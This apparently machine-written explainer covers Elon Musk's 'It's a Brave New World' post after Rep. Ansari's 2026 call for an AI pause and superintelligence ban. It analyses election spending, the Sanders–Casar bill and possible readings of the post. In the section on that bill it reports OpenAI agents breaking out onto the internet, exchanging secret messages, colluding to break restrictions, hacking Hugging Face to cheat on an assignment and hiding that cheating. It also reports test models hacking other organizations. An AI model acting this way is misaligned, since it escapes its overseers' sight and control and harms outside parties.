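# Elon Musk's "It's a Brave New World" reply to Rep. Yassamin Ansari's call for an AI pause

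## Background: Musk, Ansari and the election of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won both houses of the United States Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona posted on the social network X, calling for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Elon Musk, who owns X and runs a company that builds advanced AI models, replied "It's a Brave New World" in a post dated 5 November.

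Readers who know only that Musk has warned about AI for years may interpret his five-word reply differently from readers who know only that several hundred million dollars of his political spending had just failed. Readers also need some familiarity with what Ansari was asking for, since a pause, a slowdown and a ban are different policies, and a person can consistently want one and oppose the others.

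### Ansari and Musk

Ansari is a Democrat who represents Arizona's 3rd congressional district, a safely Democratic seat that covers much of Phoenix. She worked on climate policy at the United Nations, then won a seat on the Phoenix City Council and served as the city's vice mayor. In 2024 she ran for the House seat that Ruben Gallego was leaving to run for the Senate. The Democratic primary usually decides who wins the district, and Ansari won hers by 39 votes after a recount. She took office in January 2025.

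In her first term, Ansari has sat on two House committees, Natural Resources, and Oversight and Government Reform. A bill to halt AI development would not usually start in either, since legislation on the technology industry more often goes through Energy and Commerce. Her post therefore stated her position as a first-term member rather than a committee chair's agenda. The Oversight committee matters to Musk because it is the main investigating committee of the House and a Democrat will chair it from January 2027.

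Musk has more than one interest in the exchange. He owns the site where it took place. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026) describes him as chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The company, also called SpaceXAI, is now part of SpaceX. A law that stopped companies from training more powerful models would therefore stop one of his own. He was also the largest donor to the party that had just lost.

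### Pause, slowdown and ban

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so last year's may be ordinary today. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, though bills and campaigns define it differently.

A pause temporarily stops the development of AI beyond some level of capability, by agreement or by law. A slowdown reduces the pace of frontier development without stopping it, and its proponents usually have coordination among companies in mind. A superintelligence ban legally prohibits building or deploying superintelligence, with no fixed end date.

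Suppose a company sells a successful chatbot and has just finished a data center where it plans to train the successor with ten times as much computing power. Training is due to start next week.

Under a pause that covers anything more capable than today's best models, the company cannot train its next model until the pause ends. It can keep selling its current chatbot, but much of an expensive building may stand idle in the meantime. Under a slowdown, the company can train a larger model, but it might start in six months instead of next week, or scale up by a factor of three instead of ten, because it and its rivals have agreed to leave time for safety tests between generations. Under a superintelligence ban, training can start next week as planned, provided the result falls short of superintelligence. The ban on building anything beyond that line has no end date.

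Ansari also asked for ordinary regulation, which could leave the development schedule alone but add conditions, such as outside testing before release or a duty to report accidents.

A real case would be less clear-cut than the example because a company does not know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it. A ban on superintelligence therefore needs an advance test or a stand-in, such as a limit on computing power. If legislators set that limit low, the ban starts to work like an indefinite pause. The policies also affect competitors differently. A pause at the level of today's best model lets trailing companies catch up, while a pause on all large training runs keeps everyone in their current order. Readers therefore can't infer much from a developer's support for "a pause" without knowing where the limit would be.

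### The election, and AI's part in it

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November. Early the next morning, Mesa's *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* listed Senate seats that they had taken from Republicans in Texas, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Maine. AI was an issue in the voting mostly because of data centers, where companies train and run their models. Voters in at least 29 jurisdictions passed bans or restrictions on data centers that day, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *A Bad Day for Elon Musk and Super Intelligence* (2026), on the political blog Outside the Beltway. In Joliet Township, Illinois, nearly 80 percent voted for restrictions. Texas, where the industry expects to put a quarter of its new data centers, elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium on new projects. James Joyner,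 who writes the blog, is wary of explaining elections by single issues but thought this one had mattered "at least at the margins". Someone who votes against a data center may be thinking of the electricity bill and have no opinion on superintelligence, so these results don't amount to a vote for what Ansari asked. The two causes do overlap in practice, because larger models need more computing power and fewer new data centers would mean less of it.

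The industry had also tried to influence the result. Steinhorn (2026), in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing*, cites the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, which found that eight crypto and AI campaign groups spent over $100 million on more than 70 congressional elections between January 2025 and late July 2026, though its count does not separate AI money from crypto money. Investors and executives also gave personally. Rogelberg (2026), in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, lists among the Republicans' biggest donors the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $116.4 million, and the OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $50 million. Musk gave several times as much as any of them.

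### What Musk spent

The published totals for Musk's spending conflict less than they seem to. Mesa gives the lowest, $445.6 million through 14 October, the last date that federal filings then covered. That figure includes money from United States of America Inc., a nonprofit that Musk controls. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Deletes Posts Urging Republican Votes After Democrats Win US Midterms* puts the total at $458 million or more, also based on federal filings. The New York Times arrived at $474 million.

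According to *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Times counted disclosed donations to federal and state political groups since 1 January 2025, using records from the Federal Election Commission, the Internal Revenue Service and the states. About $216 million went to America PAC, Musk's own super PAC, a kind of political committee that may take donations of any size. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, got $168 million, and its House counterpart got $30 million. Other Republican groups and candidates received about $44 million, and about $16 million went to state efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. Without the state efforts, the sum is $458 million, so the $458 million figure most likely covers federal giving and the $474 million figure adds the states.

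Both figures are too low for the whole campaign. They leave out "dark money", which is given to groups that need not name their donors, and the federal records behind the Times's figure end three weeks before the vote. In early December, new filings added about $41 million. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes a new total of $486 million from Bloomberg, while Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (2026) repeats a figure of $515 million from CNBC. The totals again seem to differ because they start from different figures, since adding $41 million to Mesa's figure gives roughly $486 million and adding it to the Times's gives $515 million. Porter also reports that America PAC refunded $20 million to Musk after the election, which the $515 million does not appear to subtract.

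By any of these counts, Musk spent far more than the roughly $290 million he had put into the 2024 election. He had said in May 2025 that he would do "a lot less" political spending, though Mesa quotes him as adding that he would spend if he saw a reason to.

The largest share of Musk's money went to Texas, where SpaceX and Tesla have their headquarters. The Times counted about $212 million spent to help Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate, and another $12.3 million given to Texas political groups. Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1988. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had also received money from Musk, lost to Hinojosa.

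### How his candidates did

Musk's candidates lost nearly everywhere his super PAC, America PAC, spent money, but reports that this was true of everyone he supported are wrong, or at least unproven. *Midterms* (Dina, 2026) relays a CNBC analysis of the 44 federal races in which America PAC spent nearly $87 million. By Wednesday morning, Republicans had lost 29 of these and won three, with 12 undecided. Semblen's *Musk's Midterm Spending and Democratic Election Wins*, a digest of news coverage, summarizes a later Reuters count: three of 37 House candidates had won and 33 had lost, and six of seven Senate candidates had lost. That count also covers 44 races, very likely the same ones, with only two undecided.

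The wider list has 106 House and Senate candidates. Free Press Journal reports that by midday on Wednesday 19 had won, all in seats that Republicans expected to hold, while 47 had lost and 40 races remained open. A month later, Porter cites a BBC count in which 44 of the 106 lost. The number of losers should not fall as more results come in, and neither article explains the discrepancy. If the BBC is right, more than half of Musk's candidates won. But Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk's Money On Fire* (2026) quotes Wired's finding that, in the races decided by then, more than 99 cents of every traceable dollar went to a losing cause.

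The defeat also put Musk at financial and political risk. On 4 November shares in Tesla and SpaceX each fell by more than 3 percent while the wider market rose. Two weeks before the vote, Politico had reported that Democrats were drawing up possible investigations of his conflicts of interest as a government contractor and his time running the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting project, among other matters. *Musk Brutally Mocked for Attempt to Scare Dems* (Ornedo, 2026) reproduces Musk's reply on X, which began "Live by the sword, die by the sword" and then threatened whoever was "pulling the strings". Rogelberg adds that Democrats had signaled they would closely scrutinize a merger between SpaceX and Tesla that Musk was pursuing.

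Musk was more likely to face congressional investigations than an AI pause. Trump had already rejected an AI slowdown and was threatening to "veto everything" that a Democratic Congress passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, but committees can issue subpoenas for their investigations without the president's signature.

At the New York Times DealBook Summit on 19 November, Musk expressed some regret, saying "I feel pretty foolish about having spent so much money," but added that the result might have been "much worse" without it. He also said he was "not MAGA" and called Hinojosa "quite moderate". He made these remarks two weeks after his reply to Ansari, so they are weak evidence of his mood when he wrote it.

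### The deleted posts

News reports say that two posts urging people to vote Republican disappeared from Musk's X account in the hours after the election result. The evidence is better for one disappearance than for the other.

The first read "Vote red today!" and went up on election day. The Washington Post reported the next day, 4 November, that it was gone, according to *罕见！马斯克删帖了* (2026), an article in the Chinese daily Global Times (环球时报). Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk deleted 'Vote Red today' post after Republicans' 2026 midterm losses* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes then found archived evidence that the post had existed.

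In the second removed post, dated 29 October, Musk asked people to vote for Republican senators. He had pinned it to the top of his profile. Forbes reported that it was removed early on Wednesday, around the time Talarico claimed victory. Free Press Journal and Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Deletes Smug Election Posts After They Backfire*, both rely on Forbes, so they don't independently confirm its report, though nothing in the other coverage contradicts it.

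Several articles also cite Grok, which answered "True" when a user asked whether Musk was deleting such posts. This adds little evidence, because a chatbot can repeat claims from news reports or other users' posts without checking the account itself. Musk gave no reason for the deletions. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Scrubs Posts After Election Disaster* (2026) quotes The New Republic's view that he was embarrassed, which is a reasonable guess.

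Late on election night, Musk wrote that "Data centers in space" were "looking pretty appealing right now", and at about 1 a.m. he wrote that his "election-interfering space lasers" must have failed this time. He also commented on the defeat of a voter identification measure in California and, by Landymore's account, otherwise returned to promoting Grok and his companies.

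## What Ansari asked for

In her post of 4 November, Ansari urged Democrats to put three measures first "on day 1": "a pause on advanced AI development", rules for an industry she considers out of control, and a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware quotes her sentence in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

"Day 1" presumably means the opening of the new Congress in January 2027, when Ansari's party takes control of both houses. She was therefore speaking to fellow Democrats, who will decide which bills get hearings and votes. She did not name a bill or ask the AI companies directly for anything.

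### The three demands

Congress would have to order companies to pause, and Ansari did not say what level of capability or computing power the order should cover. If "advanced" means anything stronger than today's best model, the order would apply to a small group of American companies, including Musk's. A lower threshold could also affect many smaller developers. She also did not say how long the pause should last or what would end it.

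Regulation is the vaguest of Ansari's requests. Her wording covers anything from accident reports to requiring a license to release a model. Congress would need to pick or create an agency and decide what that agency may require of companies.

A ban on superintelligence would apply to anyone who might build it, including companies that don't exist yet. Ansari did not define superintelligence in a way inspectors could apply, and she did not mention penalties or say what the United States should do about developers abroad.

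Gaps like these are normal in a post on X, and Ansari's wording suggests how she would fill them. Her phrases are nearly the same as those of Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who posted on X on 3 September calling for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development" and "a permanent BAN on superintelligence", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. She was probably thinking of the bill that Sanders announced that day with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

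### Her earlier work on AI

Ansari has also raised AI issues other than superintelligence. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on AI, she brought up the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran, the technology's heavy energy use and its possible effects on the climate, according to an account posted by Rep. Min's office.

Ansari was on record about loss of control by August. On August 10, she and 18 other House members signed a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson demanding immediate open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that models under test had hacked other organizations. The signatories wanted the chief executives to answer questions under oath and wanted to hear from independent experts, but they did not ask for a pause.

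Ansari's main initiative of her own was a letter to President Trump, which House Democrats were circulating in September, as Gold (2026) reported on the 14th in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*. She urged his administration to "lead a coordinated international effort to establish a global framework" for the development of AI. This request went less far than her November post, because governments could write a pause into such a framework but could also agree on common safety tests and let development continue. It also depended on Trump, who told the UN General Assembly the following week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). With a Democratic Congress on the way, Ansari could direct her next request to her own party.

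There is no sign that Ansari had cosponsored a pause or ban bill before her post, though the evidence is thin without a list of cosponsors for the Sanders–Casar bill. Forkast noted in early September that the bill had no number, committee referral or list of cosponsors. It still had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and Roll Call names only them as its authors.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

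The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most detailed version of what Ansari asked for. Its sponsors base their argument on events from the summer. In July, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios reports that the agents also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to an assignment.

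The sponsors also quote the industry's own promises. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar say none of these companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise, and they present the bill as a way to hold them to it.

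Ansari left the length of the pause open. Sanders and Casar's bill would end it once a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to a summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The regulator would be a cabinet-level department with an expert advisory board. Companies would submit plans to it before developing a model and get its approval before releasing the model publicly, Roll Call reports.

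The pause would end only once the rules exist, so nobody can say how long it would last. Setting up a department and writing its rules would probably take more than a year, and a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department without a head. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", but the summary still sets no threshold for "advanced AI", the largest gap in Ansari's sentence.

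Under the sponsors' proposal, a company that tried to violate or circumvent the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves it. A person could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Both penalties apply to the pause as well as the ban, so a company could in principle be dissolved for starting an ordinary training run too early.

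The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. If anyone built superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by two tests, and a system that meets either one is illegal. A system meets the first if it can "match or exceed" human thinking across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

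Some products may already meet the bill's performance test. OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September, the same day that Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). People in the field generally use "AGI" for AI that equals human reasoning and "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds it. The bill's definition removes that distinction by using the word "match". If Brockman was right, Astra would have fallen under the bill's ban when it was released.

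Brockman had a product to promote, so his remark is weak evidence. Whether Astra would be legal depends mostly on which humans the regulator compares it with. Astra would very likely do at least as well as a typical adult on most written tasks, such as translating a contract, fixing a program or explaining a blood test, and so would a number of older models. Compared with a specialist in each field on a project lasting weeks, it might well fall short in enough fields to stay legal. Compared with the best human in every field, it would almost certainly stay legal. The summary doesn't specify which comparison applies, or how many domains make "a broad range".

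The sponsors' other descriptions of superintelligence differ from the summary's. Their press release refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", omitting the summary's "match". Sanders's post on X described a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate independently beyond our control, which is a much higher bar. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off, a definition based on control rather than skill. Even that definition might cover current products, because Casar had said in September that companies already had "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled".

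The test of power is harder to meet, but nobody can safely run it, because a full demonstration would mean causing the catastrophe. That may be why the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The OpenAI agents in the July incident already tried to hide their cheating, so a strict regulator could find a precursor in them without deciding whether they matched human performance.

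Sanders and Casar probably don't mean to outlaw today's chatbots, but their definition, as summarized, lets the regulator decide whether the ban covers them. Someone who supports "a ban on artificial superintelligence" because it sounds like a ban on a future machine may therefore be supporting a ban on something already for sale. Ansari doesn't indicate in her post which ban she intends.

### The objection about other countries

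Opponents of a pause mostly argue that if American companies stop, Chinese ones will overtake them. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". The evidence for a large lead is mixed. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May that a Commerce Department analysis found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was only about eight months behind the most advanced American models.

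If American companies stopped for a year while Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Chinese companies would catch up after eight months and be four months ahead when the pause ended. This rough calculation may overstate the danger, because followers can copy what leaders have already worked out and may slow down once nobody is ahead of them. The length of the pause still matters a lot, because on the same assumptions a three-month pause would leave the United States ahead.

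Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up some kind of AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States held the lead. If he is right, a country that stops first also has less bargaining power when it asks others to stop.

The sponsors reply that the bill also addresses other countries. Under the bill, US policy would be to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to keep anyone from building it. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Casar's model is the Cold War, when the United States negotiated with a rival it did not trust. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a bill for a ban in the United Kingdom too, though Britain is not the competitor that worries the objectors.

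China's position gives the reply some support. The country is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the stance of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. When the two presidents met in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. This is far from a limit on either country's models, but it gives negotiators somewhere to start.

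Some of the people who would have to stop have also said they would if others did too. An earlier press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Sanders uses these remarks to support his case, but they help the objectors almost as much, because both men's support depends on what others do.

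The bill's weak point is its timing, because the domestic pause would begin without waiting for any agreement. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere had objected to this, and answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument for binding rules over promises, but it leaves open what happens if American companies obey the rules and Chinese companies have none.

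The objection has less force against the ban. If nobody could control a superintelligence, as the sponsors believe, the country that built one first would gain no advantage, and a country would lose little by giving up the race. Opponents who expect to control such a system won't accept this argument. A pause on AI that is advanced but not superintelligent is harder to defend this way, because those models are already useful to the economy and the military.

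Seventeen Democratic senators tried to avoid the problem in September by asking Trump to raise AI with Xi. They wanted a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Ansari's own letter that month took the same approach. Her November post could mean either a mutual or a unilateral pause, but a party can put only a unilateral one on its agenda for the first day of a Congress.

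### The demand among Democrats by early December

Ansari was not the only Democrat who supported a pause, but few of the party's best-known figures had joined her. In August, Axios asked possible 2028 Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's proposed pause, and none answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Some party strategists feared that the issue would catch Democrats unprepared.

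Support grew in September, mainly on the left. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress called the superintelligence ban a top priority for both Congress and presidential hopefuls. The Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed decided that his July plan for a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration did not go far enough, and Common Dreams reported that he now backed a pause. Some allies held back from the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

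More moderate Democrats could instead support an AI safety bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was working on with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. People interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The election removed one reason for that view, because Republicans will no longer control either house, but Trump's veto threat still makes a bill with Republican support more likely to become law than a pause.

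Ansari kept up her campaign after the election. On 30 November, Ali (2026), in *How Can Dems Take on the AI Broligarchy and Fight for Affordability?*, introduced her as someone who believes people must understand this dangerous technology before companies unleash it, and asked whether other Democrats would join her. Scott Wiener, a newly elected House Democrat from California, partly answered that question the same week by calling for "very strong action" on AI in the new Congress, as Lotz (2026) reported on 3 December in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. Wiener had campaigned on "common sense" guardrails, which suggests regulation more than a halt. On 4 December, the Associated Press headline *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described the party's aim in similarly general terms. Of Ansari's three demands,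 regulation by then had the widest support among Democrats, while support for the pause and the ban still came mostly from the party's left.

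## Musk's post and what its five words can mean

Musk's whole comment was "It's a Brave New World". He did not say which of Ansari's three demands he was answering, or whether he disagreed with any of them. The English wording comes from the Indian news agency ANI, whose story the Milwaukee Sun carried as *It's a brave new world*. ANI capitalizes the last three words and shows no exclamation mark, emoji or link that might indicate his tone.

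### The form and time of the post

Musk most likely wrote a quote-post, which shows someone else's post with the user's own comment above it. *民主党议员呼吁暂停研发AI，马斯克评论* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), says he reposted Ansari's text and commented on it. ANI writes only that his comment "followed" her statement, which would also fit a direct reply.

A direct reply appears under the original post and addresses its author, while a quote-post goes out to the user's own followers, of whom Musk has a very large number. So he was probably showing Ansari's demand to his followers rather than starting a conversation with her. People on X quote posts to recommend them as well as to ridicule them, so the format alone doesn't show what he thought of hers.

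The Chinese article went online at 17:42 Beijing time on 5 November, which was 04:42 in New York, so Musk must have posted before then. Ansari had posted on 4 November, so he replied within about 29 hours. 凤凰网 also dates his post to 5 November "local time". If that means Washington time, he posted it between midnight and 04:42.

The date of Musk's post is somewhat uncertain. X converts times to the reader's own time zone, so someone in Beijing would see "5 November" on a post that Musk had sent on the evening of the 4th in America. The name of the picture file in ANI's story gives a small clue, since it contains the time 08:19 on 5 November but no time zone. If the agency's system used Indian time, the picture dates from 21:49 on 4 November in New York, and Musk had probably posted by then. If it used Coordinated Universal Time, the picture dates from 03:19 on 5 November in New York, which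 fits the Chinese account. ANI may also have prepared the picture earlier for another story about Musk, in which case the file name doesn't help date the post. A few hours' difference hardly affects the post's meaning, because either way Musk wrote it about a day after his jokes on election night and around the time that journalists were reporting his deleted election posts.

Only the original post could confirm the exact time, because the number in its web address encodes when it was created. It would also show whether Musk edited the text, attached an image or replied to anyone underneath. Even a short reply, such as "she's right", would make most of the discussion below unnecessary.

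### Where the phrase comes from

Shakespeare wrote the line around 1611 for Miranda in *The Tempest*, a young woman who has lived on a remote island since early childhood with almost no company but her father, Prospero. In the last act she sees a group of shipwrecked noblemen and cries "O brave new world, / That has such people in't!" "Brave" here means splendid. Prospero, who knows these people, answers, "'Tis new to thee." One is the brother who stole his dukedom, another is the king who helped with the theft, and a third has just plotted with that brother to murder the king. Miranda is sincere, but the audience knows what these men have done, so the line was ironic from the start.

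Aldous Huxley used the phrase as the title of his 1932 novel, *Brave New World*. The novel's World State grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes before birth and trains them in their sleep to like the work they will do. Adults have casual sex, films they can feel as well as see, and soma, a drug that takes away unhappiness without a hangover. Hardly anyone rebels, because almost everyone wants only what the state supplies.

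Huxley also has a character, John, quote the line. John grew up outside this society, on a reservation in New Mexico, and got his education from a volume of Shakespeare. He recites Miranda's words in delight when he learns that he may travel to London, and his companion asks whether he should wait until he has seen the place. Later he visits a factory staffed by identical workers, finds himself repeating the words, and goes outside to vomit. Someone who borrows the phrase from Huxley therefore probably doesn't mean it as praise.

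People who apply the title to AI are often thinking of the comfort in Huxley's novel. Chatbots could do most people's work, write their entertainment and keep them company. Almost everyone could be content but have very little say over how they lived, even though nobody had conquered them. Someone with this fear, which is close to Huxley's, could use "brave new world" as a warning about AI.

Chapter 16 can be used for the opposite purpose. In it, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, explains to John why the state restricts science. Mond considers every discovery in pure science potentially subversive and wants science kept "carefully chained and muzzled". His government leaves thousands of plans for labor-saving processes unused because too much free time makes people restless. A trial of a four-hour working day in Ireland led to unrest and higher soma use. The controls on science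 date from a devastating war, after which people would accept almost any limit in return for a quiet life. Mond was once a promising physicist himself, but he gave up research to join the rulers rather than go into exile.

An opponent of Ansari's demand could draw heavily on that chapter. She wanted the government to halt a line of research, and under the bill she probably had in mind, companies would submit plans to a federal department before developing a model. Mond has similar powers. Earlier in the novel, he forbids the publication of a biology paper he privately thinks is masterly, because it might unsettle people's beliefs.

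The comparison is unfair in an important respect, because supporters of a superintelligence ban fear that humans will lose control of a machine, while Mond fears that members of the higher castes will stop believing that happiness is the highest good. He also keeps his reasons from the public, whereas Congress would have to debate a ban openly and could later repeal it. The novel isn't a simple defense of free research either, since the World State silences its scientists only after their work has given it complete power over everyone else.

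Most people who say "it's a brave new world" probably aren't thinking about Shakespeare or Huxley. In everyday English it describes a strange new situation, with a mix of excitement and unease and often some irony. A traveler might say it at a hotel with no human at the front desk. Musk's sentence has the same form as the idiom. His capitals are only weak evidence that he meant Huxley's novel, because many people capitalize the phrase out of habit.

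### Four readings

The possible readings differ mainly in what "it" refers to. Musk could have meant the country that Ansari's policies would create, a politics in which AI comes first, the world that AI companies are building, or Washington under the Democrats.

If Musk was mocking the demand, "it" refers to an America that forbids its engineers to go any further, and the joke draws on Mond's speech. His recent posts support this reading. About a day earlier, he had posted about data centers in space and "election-interfering space lasers", and *Guess my space lasers didn't work* (Mishra, 2026) calls those posts sarcastic. As the head of an AI company, he also had a business reason to dislike a pause.

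The words are mild for ridicule, though. In October Musk had openly threatened whoever was behind the Democrats' plans to investigate him, so he was willing to be blunt with them. His reply to Ansari raised no objection to a pause, not even the common one about China. Most of his followers would also have missed a joke that depended on chapter 16, since people who know the novel by reputation tend to remember the drug and the bottled babies. He may have intended a looser mockery, along the lines of "what a future these people want", which requires no knowledge of the book.

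Another possibility is that he was remarking on how central AI had become to politics. Ansari was asking a party about to control Congress to put superintelligence at the top of its agenda, and the idiom suits a person who finds this surprising. The election had given him other examples. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches in which candidates raised these subjects. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, told his supporters "I do not work for data centers." Annie Andrews, the winner in South Carolina, wanted local people to make decisions about their communities instead of "the billionaires or data center companies". In Texas, Talarico compared his campaign to David's fight with Goliath and, by ANI's account, counted Musk himself among the powerful forces against him.

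Superintelligence was already a subject in Congress, because Sanders and Casar had announced their bill two months earlier. The election changed their party's power to pass such a bill through both houses, which is enough to explain a remark about a new world. Musk may well have meant something like that, but readers would still not know what he thought of a pause, because someone who welcomed Ansari's demand and someone who despised it could both have said the same thing.

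If Musk sympathized with Ansari, he was using Huxley's title to warn his followers that AI is bringing about the world Huxley feared and that she had good reason to be alarmed. This reading is more plausible than his donations suggest. In September he had joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI in asking the industry to slow down, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a person can want companies to slow down and still oppose a law that stops them, so the September request shows only that some sympathy was possible.

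The wording counts more heavily against reading the post as sympathetic. Musk used no word of agreement, although "yes" or "she has a point" would have been shorter and clearer. Public support from the Republicans' largest donor would have helped Ansari greatly, and anyone who wanted to give it had little reason to hide it in a literary allusion. The previous night's jokes are weaker evidence against sympathy because they were about losing an election, not the dangers of AI.

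Musk may also have been using Ansari's post only to comment on Democratic rule. Her sentence opens with "Top of the Democratic agenda", and he had just spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to keep the Democrats out of power. The rest of Miranda's line fits this reading well, since the "people" would be the new majority and Musk would be Prospero, unimpressed because he thinks he knows them already. There is no sign that he had the play in mind, but the idiom can be sarcastic in the same way without it.

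Musk chose a post about AI, which counts against reading his words as a comment on the Senate results. He could have put them above any of the thousands of posts about those results, and nobody would have connected them with superintelligence. But Ansari mentioned both subjects in one sentence, so his choice doesn't show that AI was the one he cared about.

Judging only by its wording and timing, Musk's post is more likely to be sarcasm at the Democrats' expense than sympathy with Ansari. He could be mocking her demand and commenting on the new majority at once, since someone who disliked the election result could see her post as an example of what was coming. But sarcasm is not overwhelmingly more likely, and nothing in the post rules out that he agreed with her.

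### What Musk has said since

Musk had not indicated whether he supported or rejected Ansari's proposal when 凤凰网 last updated its article, five minutes after publishing it. The article covers only the first hours after the post, and he may have returned to the subject on X without the press noticing.

He had an obvious opportunity on Wednesday, 18 November, when he was interviewed by video link at the New York Times DealBook Summit, an annual business conference. News agency reports the next day concentrated on money and party loyalty. AFP's *Musk says he feels 'pretty foolish' for failed US election spending* (2026) leads with his regret about the donations. The Associated Press story *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand* (Barrow, 2026) gives his reasons for rejecting the MAGA label. Musk wasn't sure what the word meant, but if it meant "blind adherence" to Republican policies,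 it didn't apply to him, and he saw "positives and negatives in both parties". It is unclear whether anyone asked him about Ansari or a pause.

Musk's friendlier tone at the conference may have had a practical motive. Barrow points out that the Democrats had promised a regulatory crackdown and investigations of technology companies' dealings with the Trump administration, and that several executives were trying to change their image before January. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a software company, and donated to Trump's White House ballroom, told Politico that month that he had been a Democrat his whole life. Musk had the same incentive to sound less partisan.

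Other speakers did argue about a pause. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the summit's panel about artificial general intelligence, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who has advised xAI, called for a pause on training frontier models. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink with Musk, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

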